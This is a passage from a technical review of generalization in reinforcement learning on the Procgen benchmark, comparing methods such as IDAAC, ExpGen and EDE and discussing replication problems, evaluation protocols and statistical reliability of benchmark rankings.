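Raileanu and Fergus followed the value estimates of PPO agents through a single Ninja level. After training on 200 levels, an agent's estimate rose almost linearly towards the end of the level, much like the true value. An agent can't tell from the images alone how many steps remain, so this one had presumably memorized the number. An agent trained on 10,000 levels showed no such trend.

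They also trained PPO on between 200 and 10,000 levels and found that agents trained on more levels had larger value errors and did better on new levels. This is weaker evidence, because adding levels makes memorization harder and also improves generalization for other reasons. Value error and generalization would therefore rise together even if memorizing values didn't harm the policy. A better test is whether the policy generalizes better when the value function can't shape its features.

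### How DAAC and IDAAC work

Phasic Policy Gradient (PPG) had found that giving the policy and value function separate networks isn't enough, because the policy's gradients are too sparse and noisy to train good visual features. DAAC (decoupled advantage actor-critic) uses separate networks but trains the policy network to predict the advantage as well.

The Ninja example shows why this might help. Suppose the agent wastes one step at the start and then plays as before. That multiplies its discounted return by 0.999, so the advantage of wasting the step is about −0.0098 in the first level and −0.0095 in the second. The values of the two states differ by 0.25, but the advantages differ by only 0.00025. Recognizing the level therefore improves a network's predictions much less when it predicts advantages than when it predicts values.

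The policy network, with weights θ, maximizes

$$J_{\text{DAAC}} = J_\pi - \alpha_a L_A + \alpha_s S_\pi, \qquad L_A = \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat A - A_\theta(s,a))^2\big]$$

where J_π is PPO's clipped objective, S_π is the entropy bonus and A_θ is the network's predicted advantage. The target Â comes from the separate value network, with weights φ, which minimizes

$$L_V(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\big[(V_\phi(s) - \hat V)^2\big]$$

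where V̂ is the discounted reward that followed. On each batch, the policy network makes one pass and the value network makes nine. The advantage loss has a weight of 0.25.

IDAAC (the I stands for "invariant") also discourages the policy network from encoding how far through an episode the agent is. If the features don't reveal this, they can't easily reveal how many steps remain either. A second small network, the discriminator, receives the features of two observations from the same episode and outputs a probability D that the first one came earlier. It trains on the standard classification loss, which is −log D if the first observation did come earlier and −log(1 − D) if it didn't. The layers that produce the features, called the encoder E, train against it by minimizing

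$$L_E(\theta) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log D\big(E(s_i),E(s_j)\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\big[1 - D\big(E(s_i),E(s_j)\big)\big]$$

This loss is lowest, at about 0.69, when D is exactly one half and the discriminator is reduced to guessing. If the discriminator is 90% sure, the loss is 1.20. Each side's weights stay fixed while the other side trains. The full objective is

$$J_{\text{IDAAC}} = J_{\text{DAAC}} - \alpha_i L_E$$

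with α_i = 0.001 on Procgen.

The order of two observations is sometimes relevant. In BigFish, the player's fish grows during an episode, and its size determines which fish it can safely eat. An encoder that hid the order perfectly would have to hide the fish's size. The tiny weight on this loss presumably prevents this. Raileanu and Fergus expected the method to help most in games with a hidden layout, a goal to reach and levels of varying length.

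### Returns and gaps on 16 games

They trained each method in easy mode on 200 levels for 25 million steps, with ten runs per game. The last two columns below show their per-game returns rescaled with Procgen's fixed constants.

| Method | Training levels (% of PPO) | New levels (% of PPO) | New levels (normalized) | Gap (normalized) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| UCB-DrAC | 118.9 | 139.7 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
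| PPG | 144.5 | 152.2 | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| DAAC | 131.0 | 162.3 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| IDAAC | 132.2 | 163.7 | 0.50 | 0.13 |

IDAAC did best on new levels, with a higher return than PPG in 11 of the 16 games. The paper states that both new methods also beat every baseline on training levels, but its table shows PPG ahead there by 12 points. So PPG learned the training levels better, and its performance dropped more on new ones, as expected from the argument.

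BigFish is the clearest case. PPG averaged 19.9 on training levels and 11.2 on new ones, while IDAAC averaged 21.8 and 18.5. Their training scores were similar, but PPG's score fell more than twice as much on new levels.

One of PPG's scores may exaggerate the difference. In Climber, PPG averaged 10.2 on training levels but 2.8 on new ones, half of PPO's score. Moon and colleagues later measured 8.1 for PPG on new Climber levels. With that figure, PPG's normalized return would be about 0.48, the same as DAAC's, but its gap would still be twice as wide as IDAAC's.

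Almost four fifths of IDAAC's reduction in the generalization gap relative to PPO comes from two games, Maze and Heist. In Maze, PPO scored 9.1 on training levels and 5.5 on new ones, and IDAAC scored 6.4 and 5.6. The gap narrowed because IDAAC's agents did worse on the training mazes, while their score on new ones barely changed. In Heist, the training return fell from 7.1 with PPO to 4.5 with IDAAC, and the return on new levels rose from 2.5 to 3.5, which is what a trained blind agent gets. Over the other 14 games, the average gap is 0.12 for IDAAC and 0.14 for PPO.

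In Ninja, the game that inspired the method, the gap widened from 1.4 points to 2.1, though the return on new levels rose from 5.9 to 6.8. The largest gains came in BigFish and Plunder, neither of which involves finding a way to a goal.

Raileanu and Fergus tested DAAC's design with two variants:

- DVAC keeps the separate networks, but its policy network predicts value instead of advantage.
- AAC predicts the advantage in a single shared network that also predicts value.

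DAAC did better than both AAC and DVAC in most games and about as well in CaveFlyer and Maze. AAC's weaker results suggest that value gradients hurt the policy even when it also learns from advantages. DVAC's weaker results suggest that DAAC's gains don't come only from a more accurate value network. But DAAC also beat both variants on training levels, so predicting advantages may help partly because it is a better way to learn features in general, not only because it reduces overfitting.

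The evidence for IDAAC's discriminator is weaker. Adding the discriminator to DAAC raised the score on new levels by 1.4 points, about half the standard error of the difference.

### A re-run with one setting for every game

Moon and colleagues ran the official code for both methods and found that they needed different settings for different games to reproduce the published scores. The original paper's appendix, however, lists a single setting for all of its Procgen results. Moon's team used exactly that setting, and their scores came out much lower:

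| Method | Training levels (% of PPO) | New levels (% of PPO) |
|---|---|---|
| PPG | 136.7 | 160.3 |
| DAAC | 104.4 | 136.7 |
| IDAAC | 99.7 | 129.9 |

IDAAC now trailed DAAC by about seven points, roughly two standard errors, so adding the discriminator may have hurt performance. Much of DAAC's decline came from a few games. Its return on new levels fell from 20.7 in the original experiments to 5.6 in Plunder, and from 8.6 to 4.4 in Miner. It held up fairly well in BigFish and StarPilot.

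DAAC's narrow gap did replicate. Rescaled with the fixed constants, it was 0.13 in the re-run, against 0.28 for PPG and 0.25 for PPO. But DAAC's normalized return on new levels was 0.41, below PPG's 0.49. On this evidence, PPG is the better choice despite its wider gap, unless the user can tune DAAC for each game.

### CLOP, DRIBO and a penalty on complexity

*Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced CLOP, a layer that randomly swaps nearby positions in the network's internal feature maps during training. It works like data augmentation inside the network and makes it harder for the agent to depend on a feature's exact location. CLOP generalized significantly better than PPO in 11 of the 16 games and about equally well in CoinRun and Jumper. Its only setting is the swap probability, and in three games every nonzero value tested seemed to help,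 so it needs little tuning.

*DRIBO* (2021) uses an information bottleneck, a training objective that limits how much a representation keeps about its input. The method compares several views of the same situation and is designed to keep what they share, on the assumption that anything found in only one view is a distraction. It outperformed established baselines on Procgen.

A method from 2026 doesn't specify which features are irrelevant and simply penalizes complicated policies. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* takes two observations from a training batch and blends one gradually into the other. It records how the policy network's output changes along the way and fits a sum of polynomials to the result:

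$$P(\alpha) = \sum_{k=0}^{K} c_k\,T_k(2\alpha - 1), \qquad \text{ED}(P) = \sum_{k=0}^{K} k\,|c_k|$$

Here α runs from 0 to 1 along the blend, T_k is the Chebyshev polynomial of degree k, and ED is the "effective degree". If the output changes linearly, with c₁ = 0.3, the effective degree is 0.3. Adding a ripple with c₅ = 0.1 raises it to 0.8. The agent receives a penalty proportional to the average effective degree over many pairs of images.

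With PPO on 500 hard levels and three runs per game, the penalty raised the final return on unseen levels in Dodgeball, FruitBot and StarPilot, and sped up learning in Jumper. These results cover only four games and concern return on unseen levels, not the generalization gap. The paper also reports that the penalty can fail when a simple feature is easy to exploit but unreliable. A background colour could be such a feature, since a policy that depends on it can be simple.

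### A maze with invisible walls

None of these methods had made much progress on new levels of Maze and Heist. In *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023) argued that this was to be expected. They imagined a version of Maze that hides the walls and the cheese and shows the agent only its own position, which removes all the artwork and layout it could overfit to. An agent with memory could still solve every training maze by bumping into walls, identifying the maze from its movements, and following the route it had memorized.

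They built this game and trained agents with memory on 128 mazes. The agents solved about 85% of the training mazes but did no better than an untrained policy on new ones.

The experiment shows convincingly that agents can memorize levels even from a nearly blank screen. It is a weaker argument against invariance, because hiding the walls removes information the agent needs. Methods like IDAAC are meant to discard only irrelevant features, and in the ordinary Maze the walls are visible. An agent that could use them to plan a route would do well in any maze, whatever its colours. The difficulty seems to be that an agent trained on 200 mazes can memorize 200 routes instead of learning to plan, and making it ignore colours doesn't change that.

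### ExpGen: exploring on new levels

Zisselman and colleagues looked for a behaviour that is harder to memorize than a route to the cheese, and settled on exploration. They trained a policy to spread its time as evenly as possible over the states it can reach, with no reward from the game itself. In practice, at each step the agent receives

$$r(s_t) = \log \big\| s_t - s_t^{k\text{-NN}} \big\|_2$$

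where the second image is the k-th most similar one from earlier in the same episode, with k = 2. Both images are first shrunk to 21 × 21 pixels. Retracing a path produces familiar images and a low reward, and reaching a new area produces a high one. The network has a memory unit, since it helps to know where one has already been.

In Maze, the resulting agent achieved over 90% of the score of a hand-written program that follows the right-hand wall, and it explored the entire maze in about 70% of levels. It avoided the cheese because eating it ends the episode and stops the exploration reward.

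The team then compared how much of each kind of reward agents lost on new levels after training on 200, as a percentage of their training score:

| Game | Trained to explore | Trained on the game's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1.7% | 38.8% |
| Jumper | 8.5% | 27.5% |
| Miner | 4.3% | 13.1% |

Exploration transferred better in every Procgen game except Ninja, but the size of the difference is less certain. A separate comparison in the same paper lists a loss of 7.7% in Maze for the same choice of k. The percentages also aren't quite comparable because they are based on different rewards. Even a poor explorer collects some exploration reward, while an agent that misses the cheese gets nothing. But 7.7% is far below 38.8%, and the explorer was clearly good at its task.

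An agent that explores well but avoids the cheese isn't useful by itself. The team's method, ExpGen, combines it with ten agents trained as usual on the game's reward. On a new level, the combined agent takes an ordinary agent's action if enough of the ten agree on it. Otherwise, the explorer takes over for a random number of steps to try to reach a place where the ten agree again. The number is random because a fixed one might leave the agent moving back and forth between two spots, with the explorer leading it away and the ordinary agents bringing it back.

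An earlier method called LEEP works on a similar principle. It also trains several agents, but effectively picks at random among them when they disagree. These are the average returns on new levels after training on 200:

| Game | PPO | PPG | IDAAC | LEEP | ExpGen with PPO | ExpGen with IDAAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5.6 | 5.1 | 5.6 | 6.6 | 8.3 | 7.8 |
| Heist | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 |
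| Jumper | 5.8 | 5.9 | 6.3 | 5.4 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| CaveFlyer | 5.5 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Climber | 5.4 | 2.8 | 8.3 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 9.5 |
| StarPilot | 24.9 | 47.2 | 37.0 | 3.2 | 31.0 | 39.8 |
| BigFish | 2.9 | 11.2 | 18.5 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 18.5 |
| Plunder | 7.8 | 14.3 | 23.3 | 4.4 | 5.5 | 23.6 |
| Dodgeball | 2.2 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 2.8 |

The improvement in Maze and Heist is the largest in either game among these methods. It corresponds to solving 83% of new mazes, up from 56% for PPO. ExpGen also narrowed the gap without sacrificing training performance. With PPO, its return in Maze was 9.6 on training levels and 8.3 on new ones, whereas IDAAC had narrowed the gap by getting worse at the training mazes. (For some games Zisselman and colleagues couldn't reproduce IDAAC's published results either, and used the published scores.)

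Most of ExpGen's improvement, about two points, comes from its explorer. When random actions replaced the explorer, the ten voting agents scored only 6.2 on new mazes. With the explorer, four agents did almost as well as ten, at 8.0. ExpGen also trains 11 networks for 25 million steps each, but extra training did little for other methods. PPO trained for twice as long scored 5.8, barely more than before, and IDAAC gained nothing from 100 million steps.

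Training a single agent on a weighted sum of the two rewards would take less compute. In Maze, the best such agent beat PPO but did not beat ExpGen. This makes sense because a single policy has to trade exploring against scoring in every state, while ExpGen explores only when its other agents choose different actions.

ExpGen has a setting that changes from game to game, the same weakness that Moon's team identified in IDAAC. This setting, the number of agents that must agree on an action, is 8 in Heist, 6 in Maze and 4 in Jumper. It is 1 in StarPilot, BossFight, FruitBot, CoinRun and Leaper, where any action meets the threshold and the explorer should never take over. The gain over PPO in StarPilot must therefore come from something other than exploration. Tuning is unlikely to explain the much larger gains in Maze and Heist, but an agent with one threshold for every game would probably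 do worse overall.

The scoring also suits this method. Reported returns are not discounted, so an agent that wanders through most of a maze gets the same 10 points as one that goes straight to the cheese, provided it arrives before time runs out. ExpGen's agents find the cheese in more new mazes, but they may still be poor at reading a maze and planning a route through it.

### EDE: exploring more during training

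In *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023) attributed part of the problem to what agents experience in training. An agent collects its own data, and once it has found a good route through a level, it has little reason to try anything else. On a new level, it may end up in a situation that it could easily have practised during training.

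The paper illustrates this with a 5 × 5 grid. In training, the agent always starts in one corner, and the goal is at the other end of the same row. At test time, it starts in a different corner and has to reach the same goal. The agent keeps a table with a separate entry for every square and action, so it has no images to misread or features to overfit.

The entries are estimates of Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s. The team compared two ways of exploring. The simpler one, ε-greedy, takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate. The other adds a bonus for actions the agent has seldom tried in that square, with nearly the same formula as UCB-DrAC's bandit.

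Both agents quickly learned the best route from the training start. Over 100 trials, only the agent with the bonus reliably found the best route from the new start. The ε-greedy agent did worse and varied much more, even with ε set to 0.9, the best of ten values tested. The same pattern appeared in a larger grid where a gust of wind sometimes blew the agent off course at test time.

The experiment is clean because the training returns were equal and no representation could explain the result. But the agent could have visited the test's starting square during training. In Procgen, the agent almost never sees exactly the same image on a new level, so wider exploration helps only if the network also recognizes that the new situation resembles an old one. The grid experiment shows that exploration can matter, but not how much it matters in Procgen.

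For Procgen, the team built an agent called EDE (exploration via distributional ensemble). It is a value-based agent, which learns Q and acts on it directly, with no separate policy. Agents of this kind had done much worse on Procgen than PPO and its descendants. EDE seeks out actions whose values it is unsure about, but it has to distinguish between two kinds of uncertainty:

- Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of experience, and more exploration reduces it.
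- Aleatoric uncertainty remains however much the agent explores. The Ninja example is a case of it, since the opening scene doesn't reveal whether the level is short or long.

To separate them, EDE uses a network with several heads, each of which predicts a whole distribution of possible returns as a list of N quantiles. If θ_ij is the j-th quantile from head i, and θ̄_j is its average over the M heads, the two uncertainties are

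$$\sigma^2_{\text{epi}} = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big(\theta_{ij} - \bar\theta_j\big)^2, \qquad \sigma^2_{\text{ale}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\big(\bar\theta_j - Q\big)^2$$

where Q is the overall average. Suppose two heads both predict quantiles of 0, 5 and 10. They agree that the return could be anything from 0 to 10, so the epistemic uncertainty is zero and the aleatoric is about 17. If one head instead predicts 2, 2, 2 and the other 8, 8, 8, the epistemic uncertainty is 9 and the aleatoric is zero. EDE would explore in the second case and not the first. It picks the action with the highest Q + φσ_epi, and gives each parallel copy of the game a different φ so that some explore much more than others.

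The team tuned EDE on BigFish alone and tested it on all 16 games in easy mode, with five runs each. Its median score on the full distribution of levels was almost three times that of QR-DQN, the best earlier value-based method. It also beat IDAAC on the median and interquartile mean, and roughly matched it on the mean. EDE ran about 2.4 times slower than QR-DQN.

Exploring more was not enough by itself. Two methods that sought out total uncertainty, without separating the two kinds, did worse than a plain DQN agent that didn't use uncertainty. They may waste effort returning to scenes like the Ninja opening, which stay unpredictable however often the agent sees them.

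The Procgen scores are consistent with the team's account of generalization, but they could also have a simpler explanation. Better exploration helps an agent learn its training levels, and Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu point out that this alone would raise its scores on new ones. They judge generalization by return on new levels after a given amount of play, rather than by the gap between returns on training and new levels. In the grid, training returns were equal, which ruled out better learning of the training levels as the explanation.

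### Where the two accounts conflict

The disagreement is sharpest over Maze and Heist. IDAAC's agents stopped memorizing the training levels in these games but hardly improved on new ones, which suggests that recognizable backgrounds were not the main obstacle. ExpGen's agents improved a great deal with ordinary PPO agents that had memorized as much as ever.

Exploring on new levels isn't necessarily the only solution. Trumpp and colleagues found that sharper images gave some of their largest gains in Maze and Heist, so part of the problem is that agents can't see the layout clearly. In the related game RandomMazes, PPO agents nearly closed the gap after training on 64,000 mazes. The evidence seems to show only that the invariance methods tried so far don't solve mazes when agents train on 200 levels with blurry images.

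The two approaches also have opposite memory requirements. IDAAC tries to remove information about how far through an episode the agent is, while ExpGen's explorer needs to remember where it has been. Giving PPO a memory unit slightly lowered its score on new mazes, from 5.6 to 5.4, which supports the view that a reward-seeking agent uses memory to overfit. ExpGen avoids this conflict by giving memory only to the explorer. This may be why it combines well with IDAAC, keeping IDAAC's high scores in BigFish and Plunder while adding most of ExpGen's gains in Maze and Heist.

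In BigFish and Plunder, invariance helps and exploring on new levels adds almost nothing. A wrong turn in a maze only wastes time, but exploring in BigFish soon gets the agent eaten by a larger fish. Zisselman and colleagues recognize that exploration is a problem wherever a mistake could be disastrous. They suggest also training several estimates of the advantage and using them to rule out dangerous actions, but they haven't tested this. ExpGen also doesn't help as much in every navigation game as it does in Maze. In CaveFlyer, it barely improved on PPO and did worse than PPG.

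Neither approach works in Dodgeball. Moon and colleagues reported that a different agent, DDCPG, averaged 9.0 on new levels of the game, about three times IDAAC's score, with neither IDAAC's invariance loss nor a separate explorer. The ExpGen paper, published a year later, still describes Dodgeball as a game in which all current methods fail, and asks whether it needs something completely different.

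## Audits, re-analyses and surveys of how the gap is measured

An agent can have a small generalization gap because it plays new levels well or because it plays every level badly. IDAAC, for example, narrowed its gap in Maze mostly by getting worse at the training mazes. Kirk and colleagues point out that even a random policy has a gap of about zero.

In 2026, Keshari trained PPO agents on 200 easy CoinRun levels. They averaged 5.74 on those levels and 5.72 on new ones. Both scores are close to the score of about 5 that a trained agent gets when it can't see the screen, so the gap of 0.02 is weak evidence of good generalization.

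### A random floor for eight games

Keshari argues that researchers should compare both the training score and the held-out score in every gap with a random floor, the return of a policy that picks each of the 15 actions with equal probability. The floor has to be measured on the same levels and with the same evaluation code as the agents' scores, which takes minutes. Procgen's normalization constants also include a minimum for each game, but that is a single published number, whereas the random floor has separate values for the training levels and the held-out levels.

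The main experiment covered eight games in easy mode, with 200 training levels and 8 million steps. Each game had six runs, three with the IMPALA network and three with a variant that combines image features from several scales. Keshari scored every agent in two ways. The evaluation code can either draw an action according to the policy's probabilities (sampled) or always take the most probable one (greedy). These are the average returns on 100 held-out levels, with the gap under each rule:

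| Game | Random floor | Sampled | Greedy | Sampled gap | Greedy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 | −0.23 | −1.26 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 | 1.22 | 0.88 |
| BigFish | 0.84 | 2.82 | 3.19 | 1.58 | 1.43 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 | 1.55 | 0.61 |
| Dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.09 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| BossFight | 0.09 | 1.36 | 2.28 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
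| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 | 1.54 | 0.71 |

With sampled actions, the agents scored clearly above the floor in five games. In BigFish and BossFight, all six runs beat it, but the scores varied too much for a firm conclusion. In Heist, the agents solved about 29% of new levels, compared with about 32% for random play.

Heist's gap of 1.54 therefore needs careful reading. The agents averaged 4.42 on training levels, where random play gets 3.54. So they were 0.88 above the floor on familiar levels and 0.27 below it on new ones. The remaining 0.39 of the gap is the difference between the two floors, and a random agent would have it too. (That difference is only slightly larger than its standard error, so it may be luck.)

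Keshari also trained Heist agents for 25 million steps. Their return on the 200 training levels rose to 6.94, but they averaged 3.00 on new levels, still indistinguishable from chance. The gap more than doubled, to 3.94. The longer runs also used 256 parallel games instead of 16, so training length was not the only change.

On these longer runs in Heist, IMPALA scored about 2.7 on new levels and the multi-scale network about 3.3, and neither score differs clearly from the floor of 3.15. Their gaps were 4.47 and 3.41, a highly significant difference that could be misread as evidence that the multi-scale network generalizes better.

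The same problem affects some published Heist scores. In the tests published with IDAAC and ExpGen, PPO averaged about 2.4 on new levels and PPG 2.8, so there is no sign that either beats random play. ExpGen scored 7.4, which is far above random play. These tests used different levels from Keshari's, but the random-play score is unlikely to differ by several points.

### Sampled and greedy actions

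In Miner, the sampled policy scored about five times the random floor, while the greedy version of the same network scored half the floor and fell below it in all six runs. This is surprising, since always taking the network's highest-rated action sounds like better play than sampling.

One likely reason is that greedy agents get stuck. Procgen's games are almost entirely deterministic, and the standard agent sees only the current frame. If a greedy agent's top choice is to walk into a wall, nothing on the screen changes, so it makes the same choice again until time runs out. An agent that samples its actions will eventually do something else. Random play also escapes, which would explain how greedy agents can do worse than chance.

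Another possibility is that duplicate actions divide a move's probability. Miner has three button combinations that move left. Suppose the policy gives each of them a probability of 0.15 and gives moving up 0.25. The total probability of moving left is 0.45, but the greedy rule selects up because it compares the button combinations individually.

To test whether splitting probability among actions with identical effects lowers returns, Keshari added those actions' probabilities together and picked the most probable group. This changed the type of action on 38% of steps in Miner and 73% in Heist, but returns fell slightly, to 0.47 and 0.08 respectively. Split probability therefore doesn't seem to be the main problem. The test isn't conclusive, partly because the grouping ignored actions that have identical effects only in certain situations.

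Duplicate actions also distort entropy, which researchers might use to check whether a policy has settled on particular actions. With 15 actions, the maximum entropy is ln 15, or about 2.71. A policy that always moves left, but picks among three equivalent left actions with equal probability, has an entropy of ln 3, or 1.10, even though its behaviour is completely predictable. Agents in Miner had an entropy of 2.09, 77% of the maximum, and about two thirds of it came from variation among actions with the same effect.

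No simple correction converts sampled scores into greedy ones. Greedy agents did better in all six FruitBot runs and five of six BossFight runs, but the two rules gave similar results in StarPilot. The choice of rule also changes the generalization gap, which in Heist was 1.54 with sampled actions and 0.71 with greedy ones. The greedy Heist agents scored below the random floor on both training and test levels, so the gap alone could give the false impression that they generalized fairly well.

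It is unclear how much of this applies to better agents. Keshari's agents were weak, with an average normalized score of 0.19 on new levels. They trained for about a third of the usual number of steps, with fewer parallel games and without the standard rescaling of rewards. The study tested only PPO, on half of Procgen's games in easy mode. Stronger agents often put more probability on a single action, which should make the two rules differ less. But the problem didn't disappear with longer training in Heist, where greedy agents still averaged only 0.92 on new levels after 25 million steps.

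A score above the floor is also weak evidence that a policy has learned the game, since it shows only that the policy is better than chance. Dodgeball's agents scored 1.09, significantly above the floor, but a trained blind agent scores 1.5.

### How twelve codebases choose test actions

Keshari also read the released code of twelve Procgen projects from 2019 to 2025, including the original benchmark, RAD, UCB-DrAC, PLR, DAAC, PPG and Impoola. Eleven test their agents on held-out levels, and all eleven sample the actions of their policy-gradient agents. (The exception is PPG, whose code has no held-out test.)

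Nine of the eleven don't explicitly set the rule for choosing actions when they run the test. Three of these call a function that samples by default. The other six reuse the code that collects training experience, which has to sample actions to explore. UCB-DrAC's code sets the rule explicitly, and Impoola's has a documented option for it.

This is fairly reassuring about published gaps. Sampling tests the policy that PPO trained, and Keshari found no project that measured its training and test returns by different procedures. The audit covers code, so it doesn't show that any published number is wrong. The greater risk is that someone who changes the action-selection rule, or writes new evaluation code with the greedy rule, will get very different scores without knowing why.

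The audit also found that Laskin's and Raileanu's teams both sampled test actions, so the way they chose actions doesn't explain why PPO scored lower on StarPilot in Laskin's experiments than in Raileanu's. But the teams tested at different times. Laskin's RAD is one of six projects that report a running average over test episodes played during training, while the code for Raileanu's UCB-DrAC tests a finished agent. A running average mixes several versions of the policy, so it will be lower than the final agent's score if the agent is still improving.

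The selection of test levels can affect whether a difference is statistically significant. Procgen chooses levels at random unless the experimenter fixes a seed for the selection, so a second evaluation of the same agent uses a different selection. When Keshari compared the two networks' held-out returns in Heist on three separate selections, the p-value ranged from 0.028 to 0.27, which spans the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

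### Rankings from a handful of runs

Using only a few training runs is another source of error. Two runs of the same algorithm start from different random weights and collect different experience, so their scores can differ greatly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) examines how often this variation leads to wrong conclusions.

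Their main case study used Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games that allows only 100,000 steps of play in each. They trained five algorithms 100 times per game and then checked what a researcher with fewer runs would have concluded. Most papers had used three or five runs. The usual summary, the median score over games, was very unreliable. When they artificially raised an algorithm's scores by 25%, detecting the improvement with the median took about 25 runs, and detecting a 10% improvement took about 100.

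Few laboratories can afford 100 runs, so the team proposed ways to get more out of a small number:

- A stratified bootstrap gives a confidence interval for an average over games. It draws a new set of runs for each game from the existing ones, with repeats allowed, recalculates the average, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. This works tolerably with ten runs per game, because 16 games then supply 160 scores, but with three runs the interval tends to be too narrow.
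- The interquartile mean is less noisy than the median, and a few extreme games can't dominate it as they can an ordinary mean.
- A performance profile plots, for every possible score, the fraction of runs that exceeded it. It can reveal that one algorithm is better in hard games and another in easy ones.
- The optimality gap, which Jesson and Jiang later used on Procgen, is the average shortfall from a target score, usually 1.

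The team also proposed a direct measure of how likely one algorithm is to beat another. If algorithm X has N runs on each of M games and Y has K, each game allows NK pairings of a run of X with a run of Y. Let W₁ be the number of pairings that X wins in the first game, counting a tie as half a win, and so on up to the last game. The probability of improvement is the share of all pairings that X wins:

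$$P(X > Y) = \frac{W_1 + W_2 + \dots + W_M}{MNK}$$

Suppose X scored 5, 7 and 9 in three runs of a game and Y scored 4, 6 and 8. X has the higher score in six of the nine possible pairings, so the probability that X beats Y in this game is 0.67, even though X's average is one point higher.

Agarwal and colleagues applied this to Procgen with ten runs per game of PPO, Mixreg, PLR, UCB-DrAC, PPG and IDAAC. They compared pairs of methods where the literature had claimed that one was better. UCB-DrAC had only a 40–50% chance of beating PLR. In several other pairs, the method claimed to be better had only a 50–70% chance of beating the other.

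In Raileanu's comparison, UCB-DrAC led PLR by 11 points of PPO-normalized return. This doesn't necessarily contradict the probability-of-improvement result. Most of UCB-DrAC's gain over PPO came from four games in which PPO does badly, and large gains in a few games can raise a method's average even if it loses slightly in others. The probability of improvement ignores the size of a win, so a win by 0.1 points counts as much as a win by ten. Which method ranks higher depends on whether one cares about the size of the gains or how often they occur. The team recommended normalizing with the Procgen paper's fixed constants instead of PPO's scores, to keep a few games from dominating the mean.

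The re-analysis mainly weakened claims about how the newer methods rank against each other. All of them still did better than PPO overall.

The paper also warns against reporting the best of several scores, which the organizers of the Procgen competition later admitted doing. The published result for CURL, an Atari method, was the best of ten evaluations during training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER, an older competing method, in the same way, it scored far higher than CURL's published result.

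Confidence intervals only cover the variation between runs of the same code with the same settings. Even with a careful analysis of the original IDAAC runs, nobody could have predicted the much lower scores that Moon's team got using the same settings for every game. Differences in tuning and implementation may well be a larger problem for Procgen rankings than the number of runs.

### What a seed hides

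With better statistics, researchers could tell more reliably whether an agent does worse on new levels, but not why. In their survey (preprint 2021, journal version 2023), Kirk and colleagues blame this partly on the benchmark's design. Because a single seed determines everything about a level, experimenters can choose how many levels to train on but very little else.

They compare this with an environment that exposes its settings. Suppose an agent trains in a simulated world where friction varies between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, or gravity varies between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. The experimenter can then test three abilities separately:

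- Friction of 0.7 with gravity of 1 lies inside the range the agent trained on.
- Friction of 0.5 with gravity of 0.5 combines familiar values in a new way.
- Friction of 0.2 lies outside anything the agent has met.

An agent might pass the first test but fail others, and the experimenter would learn something from which ones it failed. Procgen seeds have no such structure, so nobody can say whether seed 5,000 lies between two training seeds or outside their range. A held-out score averages over every kind of difference between levels.

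Researchers can sometimes get around this by modifying the games. Ko and Ok did so to test backgrounds and layouts separately, and Trumpp's team shifted the fish in BigFish. But each factor takes extra work to test, which the survey criticizes.

The survey argues, on more theoretical grounds, that "better generalization" isn't a well-defined aim until someone specifies which kinds of change the agent should cope with. It draws an analogy with the "no free lunch" theorems, under which, roughly, no learning algorithm is better than another when averaged over every possible problem. A method that helps an agent generalize must assume something about what stays the same between training and testing, and it will hurt performance where that assumption is false. Ignoring colour is useful in Climber, for example, but a Heist agent that ignored it completely couldn't match keys to locks.

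This warning is right, but easy to take too far. Nobody needs an algorithm that works for every possible problem. Procgen's games all involve finding objects in a small image and reacting to them, so a method could improve results on all 16 without contradicting any theorem. PPG came fairly close, improving play on new levels in most of the games. The argument does rule out inferring from a high Procgen average that a method will also cope with changes the benchmark doesn't contain.

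Kirk and colleagues recommend environments that combine random generation with settings the experimenter controls. Obstacle Tower, a 3D game, generates its floor plans by algorithm but lets researchers control the visual theme. MiniHack has a language for describing a level in as much detail as the researcher wants, and the generator fills in the rest. They also suggest visually simple games for questions unrelated to vision, since these games need less computing power. For scoring, they recommend choosing a specific problem, such as visual distractions or sparse rewards, and judging algorithms mainly by their test returns. The gap would then be used to break ties, or to help users who care more about predictable performance than about the highest average.

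Cobbe and colleagues, who designed Procgen, deliberately chose the opposite priority. They gave the level generators as much freedom as each game's basic design allowed, because they wanted varied levels to make generalization a real challenge. Agents in some games overfit even to thousands of random levels, so a benchmark that varied only two or three settings might be much easier to overfit to. The survey partly supports this choice, since it describes procedural generation as often the only good way to get a wide variety of layouts.

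Another advantage of diversity is that random levels may expose a weakness nobody had suspected, whereas a controlled test can only examine factors that somebody thought to control. But the experimenter then sees only a lower score and has to work out the reason separately. The two kinds of test seem complementary, and the design favoured in the survey would allow both in one environment.

### Baselines and protocols in 2025 and 2026

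Recent papers still mainly use the 2019 protocol, but they differ in almost every detail the critics identified. Trumpp and colleagues, for example, kept the standard protocol in easy mode but used twice the original number of training levels and half the steps in hard mode, so their hard-mode scores are not comparable with the older ones.

Some papers use only part of the benchmark. *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which studies agents that adapt from the experience in their input without changing their weights, uses BigFish, StarPilot and Miner. The best-known methods have the most trouble with new levels in other games, such as Maze and Heist.

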